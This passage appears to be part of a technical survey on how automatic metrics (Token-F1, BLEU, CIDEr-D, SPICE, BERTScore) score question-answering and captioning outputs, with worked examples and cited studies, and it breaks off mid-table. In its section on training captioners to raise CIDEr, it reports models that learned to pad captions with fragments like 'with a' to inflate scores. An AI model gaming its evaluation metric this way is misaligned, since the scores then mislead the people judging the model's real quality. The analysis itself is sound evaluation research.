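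Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that F1 agreed less with human judgment when they compared different kinds of model. They judged 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from Google searches, and F1 had a Kendall correlation of only 0.37 with human accuracy. Most of the disagreement came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which they tested with and without examples in the prompt. Without examples, it scored 27.5% on F1, but people accepted 71.4% of its answers. With examples, it came second to last on F1 and first in the human ranking. The published figures for the other ten systems give a correlation of about 0.84.

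Token-F1 often gives correct answers low scores because they are longer than the reference answer. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), graduate students judged 1,200 answers from four models and accepted 961 as correct. The accepted answers had an average F1 of 0.45, and the rejected ones 0.10. A pass mark of 0.5 would have passed only 39% of the correct answers and 3.8% of the incorrect ones. Of the 448 correct answers that scored 0.3 or less, 61% just said more than the reference.

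Wrong answers rarely scored well in that study, unlike "the dog is on the right" in the table above. This is probably because the references averaged just over two words in two of the three datasets and were often names. A wrong name usually shares no words with the right one. False acceptances are more likely when references are full sentences or when the possible answers have similar wording, as in ROPES.

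More recent evidence also suggests that Token-F1 works best on short names. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate its own confidence better, which requires deciding whether pairs of the model's answers mean the same thing. The researchers replaced the language-model judge that made this decision with an F1 threshold, then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, where answers are short names, AUROC fell by at most 0.019. On MS MARCO, it fell by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another. The threshold that best matched the judge was 0.5 for two model families and 0.8 for a third, so no single F1 score could serve as the cutoff for treating two answers as equivalent.

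### Recall, keywords and lists

Researchers have changed Token-F1 in several ways to deal with these problems. The simplest is to drop precision and report only recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. "It is on the left side of the picture" then gets full marks against the reference "left". In the 2023 study of instruction-following models, recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.47 for F1. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports similar results for 171,228 answers, although it used a language-model judge instead of human verdicts. When models received more retrieved text, they wrote longer answers and their F1 fell, but recall stayed steady and closely tracked the judge.

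However, recall does not penalize guessing. "Left or right" gets full marks whichever side the dog is on, and so does an answer that contains the right word and then contradicts it.

Another approach is to shorten the answers before scoring them. In *Cognition on Graph* (2026), a language model sees the question and the response, but not the reference, and extracts a concise final answer for Token-F1 to score. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) reports scores before and after simplifying the answers, because the systems it compares use different prompts and so produce answers of different lengths. Shortening removes most of the length penalty, but an extraction mistake can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shortening also doesn't help with "left" and "right", which Token-F1 still counts as one word each.

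In *WebQA*, Chang, Narang and colleagues (2021) designed a keyword score for a multimodal benchmark that requires full-sentence answers. They objected that plain F1 rewards a model for copying the question even if the key word is wrong. In one example, a model was asked what a sculpted bust is wearing on its head. It repeated the question's wording and named a helmet, but the bust is wearing a flower wreath. That answer would have an F1 of 0.88 against a reference with the same wording and the correct headgear.

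WebQA therefore has a short keyword answer for each question alongside its full-sentence answers. For questions about colour, shape, number or yes/no, the scoring program ignores every word that isn't a possible answer of that type, then calculates F1 on what is left. If the keyword is "yes" and the model writes a long sentence beginning with "No", only "no" remains and the score is 0. For all other questions, the program calculates the recall of the keywords. To discourage long lists of guesses, it then multiplies the accuracy score by a separate fluency score.

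Chang and colleagues used F1 for the closed categories to stop models from writing both "yes" and "no". F1 reduces the reward for this but doesn't remove it. An answer with both words has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67, more than the 0.50 a model would average by guessing at random. The fluency score may reduce this advantage.

Questions that ask which of several named things has some property are also a weak point. WebQA scores them by recall, so a model can get full marks by repeating all the options from the question. PICa, a system built on GPT-3, scored 70.1% on these questions both with and without the sources needed to answer them. Copying the options could explain part of that score, but so could guessing between them.

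Partial credit makes more sense for lists, because a model that correctly names three of the four countries a question asks for has given three of the four facts. Set-based F1 applies the same formula to whole items instead of words. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference items that the model found. In this example, precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. If the model adds a wrong country, F1 falls to 0.75.

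The program still has to decide whether two items match. *ListQA* (2026), a text-only benchmark of factual lists, uses a language-model judge for this. Human graders checked 3,313 items and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them (κ = 0.79). Across 571 answers, F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with those based on the human verdicts. This is much better than the results for word-based F1, but the judge handles the difficult task of matching items, and the formula only adds up its verdicts.

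### Token-F1 in multimodal research in 2026

Multimodal benchmarks still use Token-F1, often together with a language-model judge. *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal memory, includes it because it captures partial matches and is more fine-grained than exact match. Token-F1 scores are indeed finer-grained, but Bulian and colleagues' results are a reason not to read them as degrees of correctness.

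*M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Token-F1 more selectively. The benchmark has 5,150 questions about long conversations that include images and documents. For multiple-choice questions, it reports only exact match. It also reports only exact match when the answer is an image's file name, such as "img_60", because every name starts with "img". If the program splits the name at the underscore, the wrong answer "img_61" shares one of its two tokens with the reference and scores 0.5. The paper calculates a set-based F1 for file-name answers, but only to diagnose errors.

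For the other questions, the judge makes up half of the overall score, and Token-F1, exact match and BLEU-1, another word-overlap score, make up a sixth each. Unlike SQuAD, M3Exam compares the answer only with the first reference when it calculates F1. This can matter for dates. In one example, the first reference is "2023-10-10" and the second is "October 10, 2023". A model that gives the second form gets half marks on M3Exam's version of exact match, which gives partial credit for alternative references. But its F1 is 0 if the clean-up deletes the hyphens, because the first reference then becomes the single token "20231010".

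F1 and the judge can also rank models in opposite orders. On questions about a single conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26 on F1 and 0.61 from the judge, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored 0.56 on F1 and 0.29 from the judge. The reference answers to these questions are at most three words long, so extra words in an answer sharply lower its F1. That could explain Claude's low F1, but not why the judge gave Doubao such a low score.

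Researchers also use Token-F1 to argue that a new training method improves the content of answers. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train vision-language models on unlabelled test questions. An earlier method, TTRV, rewards answers that the model gives often. It turned 4,131 answers from wrong to right under exact match, but in 72.3% of these cases the original response already contained an accepted answer, so TTRV had mostly taught the models to answer in the expected form. The paper's own method, TTIQ, rewards answers that depend on both the image and the question.

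They report that TTIQ also has the highest average Token-F1 and suggest that it therefore improves more than the form of the answers. The table shows averages over eight datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Score | Before training | TTRV | TTIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Exact match | 54.44 | 56.31 | 58.77 |
| | Token-F1 | 61.65 | 62.16 | 63.53 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Exact match | 52.25 | 59.76 | 62.41 |
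| | Token-F1 | 59.94 | 65.23 | 66.96 |
| InternVL3-8B | Exact match | 65.67 | 66.37 | 66.94 |
| | Token-F1 | 70.22 | 69.79 | 70.76 |

A higher Token-F1 is weak evidence for this claim, because F1 also rises when a model gives the same answer in fewer words. If the reference is "red", shortening "The metallic cylinder is red" to "Red" raises F1 from 0.40 to 1. TTRV raised the 4B model's F1 by 5.3 points, even though most of its corrections across the three models changed only the form of the answer. TTIQ's gain of 7.0 points on that model could therefore also come largely from changes in form.

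The 8B results support the claim somewhat better. TTRV raised exact match but lowered F1, while TTIQ raised both, so F1 did not simply track exact match. But TTIQ's gain in F1 was only 0.5 points. He and colleagues give more direct evidence by comparing individual answers. Among the questions TTIQ got right and TTRV got wrong, slightly more than half of the corrections changed the content of the original answer.

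## CIDEr and other n-gram scores

Token-F1 ignores word order, so it gives "the cat is chasing the dog" a perfect score against "the dog is chasing the cat". Scores based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, are sensitive to order because moving a word breaks the runs around it. Captioning researchers borrowed their first n-gram scores from machine translation and summarisation, and later designed CIDEr and SPICE for captions. All of these scores compare a text with one or more reference texts.

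### BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and SPICE

BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in a reference. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that the COCO evaluation server uses. It computes precision over the whole test set for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results, and lowers the score if the captions are shorter than the references. Each n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it appears in a single reference, so extra repetitions don't raise the score.

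Two captions can get a high BLEU score even if they describe different scenes. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) compares "a kid is playing in the park with a kite" with "a dog is playing in the park with a ball". The BLEU formula gives this pair 0.66. Chen, Fang and colleagues scored human captions on COCO against five other human captions per image and got a BLEU score of only 0.217.

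ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then combines precision and recall, giving recall somewhat more weight. The sentences about the dog and the cat share four of their six words in order ("the … is chasing the"), so the score is 0.67.

METEOR matches words in the candidate to words in the reference, starting with identical words, then synonyms, words with the same stem and paraphrases. The score is a weighted mean of precision and recall, reduced if the matched words are split into many fragments. If there are several references, METEOR uses the best match.

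*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) discards most of a caption's wording and uses a parser to turn the caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" becomes six items: girl, court, young girl, standing girl, tennis court, and girl on top of court. SPICE merges the lists from all the reference captions and calculates F1 between the candidate's items and the merged list. An item gets credit only if all its parts match, and words match if they share a stem or are synonyms in the WordNet dictionary.

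SPICE scores are low even for good captions, because a single sentence can't cover everything that many references mention. Human captions scored 0.074 on COCO images with 40 references each. SPICE has the advantage that it can score each type of item separately. The best entry in the 2015 COCO captioning contest scored higher than human captions on colours (0.063 against 0.055) but lower on counts (0.033 against 0.095).

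### How CIDEr is calculated

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how closely a caption matches what most people would write about an image. The original score has five steps:

1. Reduce every word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish".
2. Count the runs of one, two, three and four words in the candidate and in each reference.
3. Give each run more weight if it is rare across the dataset's images.
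4. For each length of run, calculate the cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted counts and those of each reference. This is 1 if the two sets of counts have the same proportions and 0 if they have no runs in common.
5. Average the similarities over the references, then over the four lengths.

In symbols, $h_k(s)$ is the number of times run $k$ appears in sentence $s$, $|I|$ is the number of images, and $d_k$ is the number of images with run $k$ in at least one reference. The weight of the run is

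$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \, \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}.$$

If $g^n(s)$ is the list of weights for runs of length $n$, the score of a candidate $c$ with references $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

The logarithm gives common words little weight. In a set of 5,000 images, a word that appears in the references for half the images gets a weight of 0.69, one that appears for five images gets 6.9, and one that appears for every image gets zero.

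CIDEr averages over the references, whereas METEOR and Token-F1 take the best match, so CIDEr favours typical captions. A caption identical to one of five references but sharing nothing with the other four gets only a fifth of the maximum CIDEr score.

### CIDEr-D and the length penalty

Vedantam and colleagues worried that developers would find ways to raise the score without writing better captions, so they also proposed a sturdier version, CIDEr-D. It drops stemming, so the candidate needs the correct form of each word. It limits the credit for a repeated run to the number of times the reference contains it, and it multiplies each similarity by a penalty for differences in length. For a single reference $s$, the calculation for runs of length $n$ is

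$$10 \cdot e^{-\frac{(l_c - l_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot \frac{\min\left(g^n(c),\, g^n(s)\right)\cdot g^n(s)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s)\rVert}, \qquad \sigma = 6,$$

where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the lengths of the two sentences in words. The factor of 10 only changes the scale, so the maximum is 10. Human captions on COCO averaged 0.854 with five references. Many papers multiply by 100 and would print this as 85.4. The COCO server adopted CIDEr-D, and papers and software often call it simply "CIDEr".

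The length penalty is mild for small differences and severe for large ones. A caption six words longer than its reference keeps 61% of its score, one 12 words longer keeps about 14% ($e^{-144/72} = e^{-2}$), and one 20 words longer keeps about 0.4% ($e^{-400/72}$). If all runs have equal weight and no word repeats, a 22-word caption that contains a ten-word reference in full and adds 12 words of true detail scores about 0.9 out of 10. Without the penalty, it would score 6.4.

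This rule suited the short captions of 2014 but not the longer ones models write now. The references in Vedantam and colleagues' photograph dataset averaged 8.8 words. *MMGenBench* (2024) reports a median length of 39 words for captions from 68 models. Against a ten-word reference, the factor for a 39-word caption is about 0.00001, so its score is practically zero whatever it contains.

*X-Fusion* (2025) reports a CIDEr score of 0.00001 for long InternVL captions scored against COCO's short human captions. The paper attributes this to low n-gram overlap, but if it used CIDEr-D, the length penalty alone could explain a score that low.

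Longer captions can also be more useful. *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark of how well captions can replace their images, compared prompts that produced captions of 21, 317 and 471 words on average. Going from 21 to 317 words improved the results by 33.8%, but going to 471 words added only 0.35%. With ten-word references, CIDEr-D's length penalty would cut the 21-word captions' score to about a fifth and the 317-word captions' score to zero.

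### One-word answers

CIDEr gives short answers low scores even when they match the reference exactly. It averages similarity over runs of one, two, three and four words, and a one-word answer has no runs longer than one. In the copy of the released code included in xmodaler, an open-source captioning toolkit, the similarity for a given run length stays at zero if the candidate or reference has no runs of that length, but still counts towards the average. A perfect one-word answer therefore gets 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average to 0.25, or 2.5 out of 10. A perfect two-word answer gets 5, a three-word answer gets 7.5, and only answers of at least four words can reach 10.

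On a benchmark where every reference is one word, this only changes the scale. When references differ in length, a correct four-word answer adds as much to the average score as four correct one-word answers. The references in GQA average 1.06 words, so if none is longer than four words, a model that matched every reference would average only about 2.65.

Rarity weights are also misleading when references are short. The code gives the maximum weight to any word that appears in no reference. This is reasonable for an odd word in a caption, but one-word references rarely contain "it" or "is", so the code treats these common words as extremely rare. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 questions with one-word references, and the reference for 100 of them is "red". For those questions, the answer "red" scores 2.5 and "it is red" scores about 0.7, mostly because "it" and "is" each have more than twice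 the weight of "red".

### Scores depend on the test set

Because the weights come from the dataset, the same caption and reference can score differently in different benchmarks. Suppose the reference is "zebra sleeping" and a model writes "zebra grazing". In a collection of 1,000 everyday photographs, "zebra" might appear in the references for ten images, and "sleeping" and "grazing" for 100 each. The similarity for single words is 0.80. In a safari collection where "zebra" appears for 500 of the 1,000 images and the other counts are unchanged, it is 0.08.

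Vedantam says in the notes to the released code that it takes its weights from the references supplied with the test, so a dataset with one image always scores zero. For very small tests, he recommends using weights from COCO's validation set instead. Other software, such as xmodaler, loads saved weights, and *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) took them from the training captions. A CIDEr score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the source of its weights.

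Human-written text also scores very differently across datasets. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, scored each set of human references against the remaining ones. CIDEr-D averaged 0.88 on COCO, 0.63 on English video captions, 0.42 on Chinese captions of the same videos, and 2.20 on English translations of Chinese text. The number of references and the variety of wording also differ, so the weights are only one cause. But a model that scores 0.9 could match human writers on COCO and be far below them on the translations.

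### A wrong colour can beat a correct paraphrase

In the invented example below, the reference is "a black dog sleeps under the wooden table". Each candidate also has eight words, so there is no length penalty. For simplicity, all runs have equal weight, which makes each similarity the share of runs that match.

| Caption | Verdict | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
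| a white dog sleeps under the wooden table | wrong colour | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 7.1 |
| a black dog sleeps on the wooden table | wrong relation | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 5.7 |
| beneath the table a black dog is napping | right | 5/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 2.7 |

Both wrong captions score more than twice as much as the right one. The wrong relation lowers the score more than the wrong colour does only because "on" is in the middle of the sentence, where changing it breaks more of the longer runs of words. Real rarity weights would change these numbers, and a very rare colour word could reverse the order, but "black" is common in descriptions of everyday photographs.

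SPICE would help here only if its dictionary matched the paraphrased words. If the items are listed by hand in the style of Anderson and colleagues' example, each wrong caption has five of its six items right and scores 0.83. The correct caption scores 0.91 if the program matches "napping" with "sleeps" and "beneath" with "under", but 0.55 if it matches neither.

Caglayan and colleagues tested similar changes on COCO. They treated one human caption per image as a model's output and scored it against the others. Replacing every "woman" with "man" lowered CIDEr-D only from 0.896 to 0.889, partly because "woman" made up 0.54% of the words. If captions averaged ten words, about one caption in 19 changed, and each of those lost roughly 15% of an average score, which is still a small loss for getting the main subject of the picture wrong.

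By contrast, replacing every "a" with a meaningless placeholder lowered the score to 0.490. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words removes much more of the meaning, but it lowered the score to 0.500. Rarity weighting gives "a" almost no weight by itself, but the word is also part of many longer, rarer word sequences, which no longer match once it is replaced.

The weighting protects CIDEr-D against generic captions. Caglayan and colleagues submitted "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" for every image in the COCO test set. That caption scored 46.4 on BLEU-1 and 0.07 on CIDEr-D, compared with 75.2 and 1.06 for a strong captioning model of the time.

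### The first comparisons with human judgement

The original tests of CIDEr measured how closely captions resembled human ones, not whether they were true. Vedantam and colleagues showed crowdworkers a reference caption and two candidates, without the image, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They repeated this with 48 references per image and took the majority choice. They deliberately asked about similarity rather than preference, noting that the caption people like best is often not the most typical one.

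CIDEr agreed with the majority of human judges on 84% of 4,000 caption pairs, but this average includes some very easy comparisons. When one of two human captions described a different image, CIDEr picked the right caption 99.7% of the time. When both captions came from machines, agreement was 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of comparisons each captioning system won according to CIDEr correlated at 0.98 with its share according to people, but this is a weak test because it covers only five systems.

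Anderson and colleagues used ratings from the 2015 COCO contest, which had 15 entries plus a set of human captions. The table shows the correlation between each score's average for each system and two kinds of human judgement.

| Score | Share of captions judged at least as good as a human's | Average correctness rating |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 |
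| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SPICE's lead over CIDEr is large on overall quality but much smaller on correctness, the judgement closest to accuracy. Some of the lead on overall quality probably comes from a single outlier, the set of human captions, which SPICE ranked first and CIDEr seventh. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.63 with ratings of how detailed the captions were, so it tended to give higher scores to systems whose captions were less detailed. CIDEr's correlation with those ratings was −0.21, which was not statistically significant. Later studies have tested these scores on more recent captions and on answers to questions about images.

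### Training captioners to raise CIDEr

Captioning models originally learned to predict the next word of human captions. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) added a second stage that trains the model on the evaluation score itself. For each image, the model produces one caption by drawing words at random from its probabilities and another by always choosing the most likely word. The program scores both against the human captions. Training then makes the words of the random caption more likely if it scored higher than the other caption and less likely if it scored lower, by an amount that depends on the gap between the scores.

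A combination of four models trained this way scored 114.7 on the COCO server, against a previous best of 104.9. Rennie and colleagues also trained a simpler model on each of four scores in turn. The first row of the table shows the model's scores without the second stage. The other rows show the change in points after each kind of training. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Second stage trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
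|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each score rose most when the model trained on it. Training on METEOR raised METEOR but lowered the other three scores, so a gain in only the score used for training is poor evidence of better captions. Training on CIDEr raised all four, which is more encouraging, but the other three also reward overlapping words and could have risen for the same reasons CIDEr did.

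Rennie and colleagues judged from examples that CIDEr training mainly made their weaker models more confident, while their better models also became more accurate. For a test picture of a red car in the water, one weaker model described a person on a boat before the training and a man riding a boat afterwards. Its typical probability for each word rose from 0.43 to 0.88.

The training also produced unfinished sentences. In early runs, Rennie and colleagues found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D. They solved this by counting the end of the sentence as a word, so unfinished captions lost credit.

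*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports the same fault in its own run of the method, which may have lacked that fix. The model ended 46.44% of its captions with phrases such as "with a" or "on a". One of these captions, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, far above the average.

*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) attributes these endings to CIDEr's design. The length penalty lowers the scores of short captions, and common phrases carry little weight, so a model can pad a caption with them without lowering its score much. Adding SPICE to the training score caused a different problem, because SPICE didn't penalise repeating the same item.

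In Guo and colleagues' experiments, CIDEr training raised the basic model's CIDEr score from 89.8 to 101.8. Cutting off the bad endings reduced it to 96.1, so those endings accounted for almost half of the gain. METEOR rose from 24.2 to 24.6 with the training, then fell to 23.9 without the endings, below its level before the training.

To prevent bad endings, Guo and colleagues allowed the model to use only runs of words that appeared at least five times in the training captions. A stronger model trained this way had a CIDEr score of 102.0, compared with 105.7 after ordinary CIDEr training. Volunteers still preferred the restricted model's captions. In 1,000 comparisons on 200 images, they chose it 400 times and the other model 251 times, and called the rest equal. The restricted model also copied fewer captions from the training data, with 77.83% of its captions absent from that data, compared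 with 59.28% for the other model. The volunteers judged overall quality, so their choices don't show which model made fewer factual mistakes.

More recent captioners train on other scores, but length is still a problem. *BalCapRL* (2026) reports that without length control, its model's captions became shorter than before training, possibly because a shorter caption has less room for mistakes. Setting a minimum length largely prevented this. Allowing longer captions generally improved results on CaptionQA and on DCScore, a score for detailed captions, but lowered them on CapArena.

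## BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity

N-gram scores such as CIDEr give no credit for "napping" when the reference has "sleeps". METEOR and SPICE give credit only if a dictionary links the two words. BERTScore replaces the dictionary with a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Two different words earn partial credit if their vectors are similar. BERTScore therefore gives high scores to many paraphrases, but also to some sentences that mean the opposite of the reference.

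### Word vectors and cosine similarity

An encoder is a language model that converts text into vectors. The encoders BERT and its successor RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words in large amounts of text. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "sleeping" and "napping" in "the dog is ___ on the sofa", end up with similar vectors. The vectors also depend on context, so "bat" gets a different vector in a sentence about baseball than in one about caves.

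Cosine similarity, which CIDEr applies to weighted word counts, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per word, but the formula is the same.

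### The BERTScore calculation

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a score with four steps:

1. Run the candidate and the reference separately through the same encoder to get a vector for each word. The encoder splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own vector.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every word in the candidate and every word in the reference.
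3. Match each word to the most similar word in the other text.
4. Average these best similarities over the candidate's words to get precision, and over the reference's words to get recall. F1 combines the two in the same way as Token-F1.

With $c$ for the candidate's word vectors and $r$ for the reference's,

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{u \in c}\max_{v \in r}\cos(u,v), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{v \in r}\max_{u \in c}\cos(u,v).$$

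Suppose the reference is "black dog" and the candidate is "little puppy". The table gives invented similarities.

| | black | dog |
|---|---|---|
| **little** | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **puppy** | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The highest values in the two rows are 0.70 and 0.90, so precision is 0.80. The highest values in the two columns are 0.60 and 0.90, so recall is 0.75. F1 is 0.77, whereas Token-F1 would be 0 because the texts share no words.

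Both "little" and "puppy" match "dog" here. The matching is greedy, so BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, even if that word is already paired. Zhang and colleagues also tried finding the best overall match between the two sentences, but this brought no consistent improvement. With several references, BERTScore keeps the highest score, so a candidate only has to resemble one of them.

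An optional setting gives rare words more weight, as in CIDEr. The weight of a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of references in the test set that contain it. If "black" appears in 5% of the references and "dog" in 37%, their weights are about 3 and 1. Recall in the example then falls from 0.75 to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.60 + 1 \times 0.90}{3 + 1} = 0.675,$$

because the candidate has no good match for the rarer word. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

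### Baseline rescaling

In theory BERTScore runs from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated sentences score high. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored language models' answers to Reddit questions against people's replies. With RoBERTa as the encoder, each model's average F1 was between 0.853 and 0.866. Pairing the answers with replies to a different question still gave an average of 0.84.

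Large differences between models can therefore look small on BERTScore. *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt et al., 2026) tested models that write reports on spinal MRI scans. On METEOR, ChatGPT-5.0 scored 21.3 and the 13-billion-parameter version of VILA-M3, a medical model, scored 2.3. On BERTScore, they scored 91.1 and 87.3.

Zhang and colleagues proposed rescaling to make the numbers easier to read. For each encoder, they paired a million random sentences from the web and averaged their scores to get a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

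$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b},$$

so a typical unrelated pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. The figures in *RECOM* imply a baseline of about 0.817, which turns a raw score of 0.866 into 0.27. A paper that reports 0.87 and one that reports 0.27 may be describing equally good answers.

Rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change the ranking of the candidates or the correlation with human ratings. If a wrong answer scores above a right one before rescaling, it still will afterwards.

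### Sentence-BERT and BLEURT

Sentence-BERT represents a whole text as one vector. Scores of this kind pool the word vectors, for example by averaging them, and then compare two sentences by cosine similarity (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026). Developers train encoders like Sentence-BERT on pairs of sentences so that only related sentences get similar vectors. This largely removes the problem of the high baseline. In *RECOM*, answers paired with replies to the wrong question had an average similarity of 0.05 on one such encoder, compared with 0.29 for correctly paired ones.

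A sentence embedding summarises a whole text in a single vector, so changing one word may hardly affect the vector. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) tested a popular sentence encoder on deliberately damaged translations and found that it was insensitive to most kinds of damage.

BLEURT takes the reference and candidate together and outputs a score directly. Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations, so in principle it can learn that some words matter more than others. Zhang and colleagues caution that metrics trained this way need expensive human ratings and may work poorly in new domains. The translation ratings include no examples of right and wrong answers to questions about a picture.

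But training can correct specific faults. The 2023 study trained BLEURT further on sentences paired with their negations. The resulting score, NegBLEURT, was more sensitive to negations and opposites than any other score compared, and at least as good as BLEURT at detecting other errors.

### The evidence in favour of BERTScore

BERTScore can credit a correct answer that shares no words with the reference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore matches "foreign" with "imported" and "like" with "prefer".

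This improved agreement with human ratings of translations. BERTScore's F1 had a higher Kendall correlation than BLEU with ratings of single sentences for all seven languages translated into English. For German, the correlation was 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU, and for Czech it was 0.40 and 0.23.

BERTScore was also better than BLEU at telling real paraphrases from pairs of sentences that use the same words to say different things, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". On a set containing both kinds of pair, BERTScore's AUROC was 0.685, while BLEU's was 0.527, close to chance. At 0.685, a false paraphrase still outscores a real one about three times in ten.

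Small grammatical changes also affect BERTScore less. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "a", CIDEr-D fell by nearly half and BLEU by 53.8%, but BERTScore fell by only 12.9%.

The original evidence on captions is more mixed. For 12 entries in the 2015 COCO contest, Zhang and colleagues compared each system's average metric score with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

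| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall, with rarity weighting | 0.917 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| SPICE | 0.759 |
| METEOR | 0.606 |
| CIDEr | 0.438 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |

Only the recall version of BERTScore beat the older scores. The F1 version, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for general use, did worse than CIDEr. Recall probably did better because people cared most about whether a caption mentioned the main content of the image, which recall measures. The exact values are uncertain because the test included only 12 systems, but the gap between recall and F1 is very large. This test therefore doesn't justify reporting F1 on captions.

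### Opposites, negations and numbers

The training that gives "sleeping" and "napping" similar vectors also gives "left" and "right" similar vectors, because either word can fill the gap in "the dog is on the ___". The same is true of "open" and "close", "Monday" and "Tuesday", or "seven" and "eight". An encoder can use the rest of the sentence to adjust each word's vector, but when two answers differ by only one word, that context is the same for both.

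*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) is a multimodal benchmark of 1,677 images, each paired with an indirect remark, such as a joke about an unpaid electricity bill. The model has to work out what the speaker wants someone to do. Nam and colleagues considered scoring free-text answers with BERTScore, but "open the window" and "close the window" got an F1 of 0.939. They made multiple choice the main format, partly because opposite instructions could score this high and partly because a remark can have several reasonable interpretations.

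Some of that 0.939 comes from the high baseline. Rescaling with the baseline from *RECOM* would lower it to 0.67, which is still a high score for the opposite request. Token-F1 would give the pair 0.50 under SQuAD's rules.

Averaging weakens the penalty further in longer sentences. Suppose two ten-word sentences differ in one word, the differing words have a similarity of 0.8, and all the others match perfectly. The raw score is 0.98. Rescaling with the same baseline gives 0.89, close to Token-F1's 0.90, so in this example the encoder penalizes the error about as much as counting words would.

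Zhang and colleagues found such errors in their own data. They ranked 560 German–English translations from most to least similar to the reference, first by human rating and then by BERTScore:

- One translation said "English" where the reference said "the German language". People ranked it 558th and BERTScore 131st.
- Another said "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". People ranked it 413th and BERTScore 135th.
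- A third gave a man's height as 1.80 metres, where the reference had 5ft 11in. People ranked it 124th and BERTScore 551st.

The last example is a false rejection, and it shows that similar vectors don't amount to arithmetic.

#### Controlled edits

Single examples can't show how common these failures are, so other researchers have systematically edited many texts and measured the effect. Palau and colleagues edited real reports on spine scans. Some edits kept the diagnosis and changed only the wording or layout, for example by adding a standard heading or repeating sentences. Others reversed a finding or moved it to a different part of the spine.

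| Edit | Does the diagnosis change? | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial changes to the structure | No | 11.5% |
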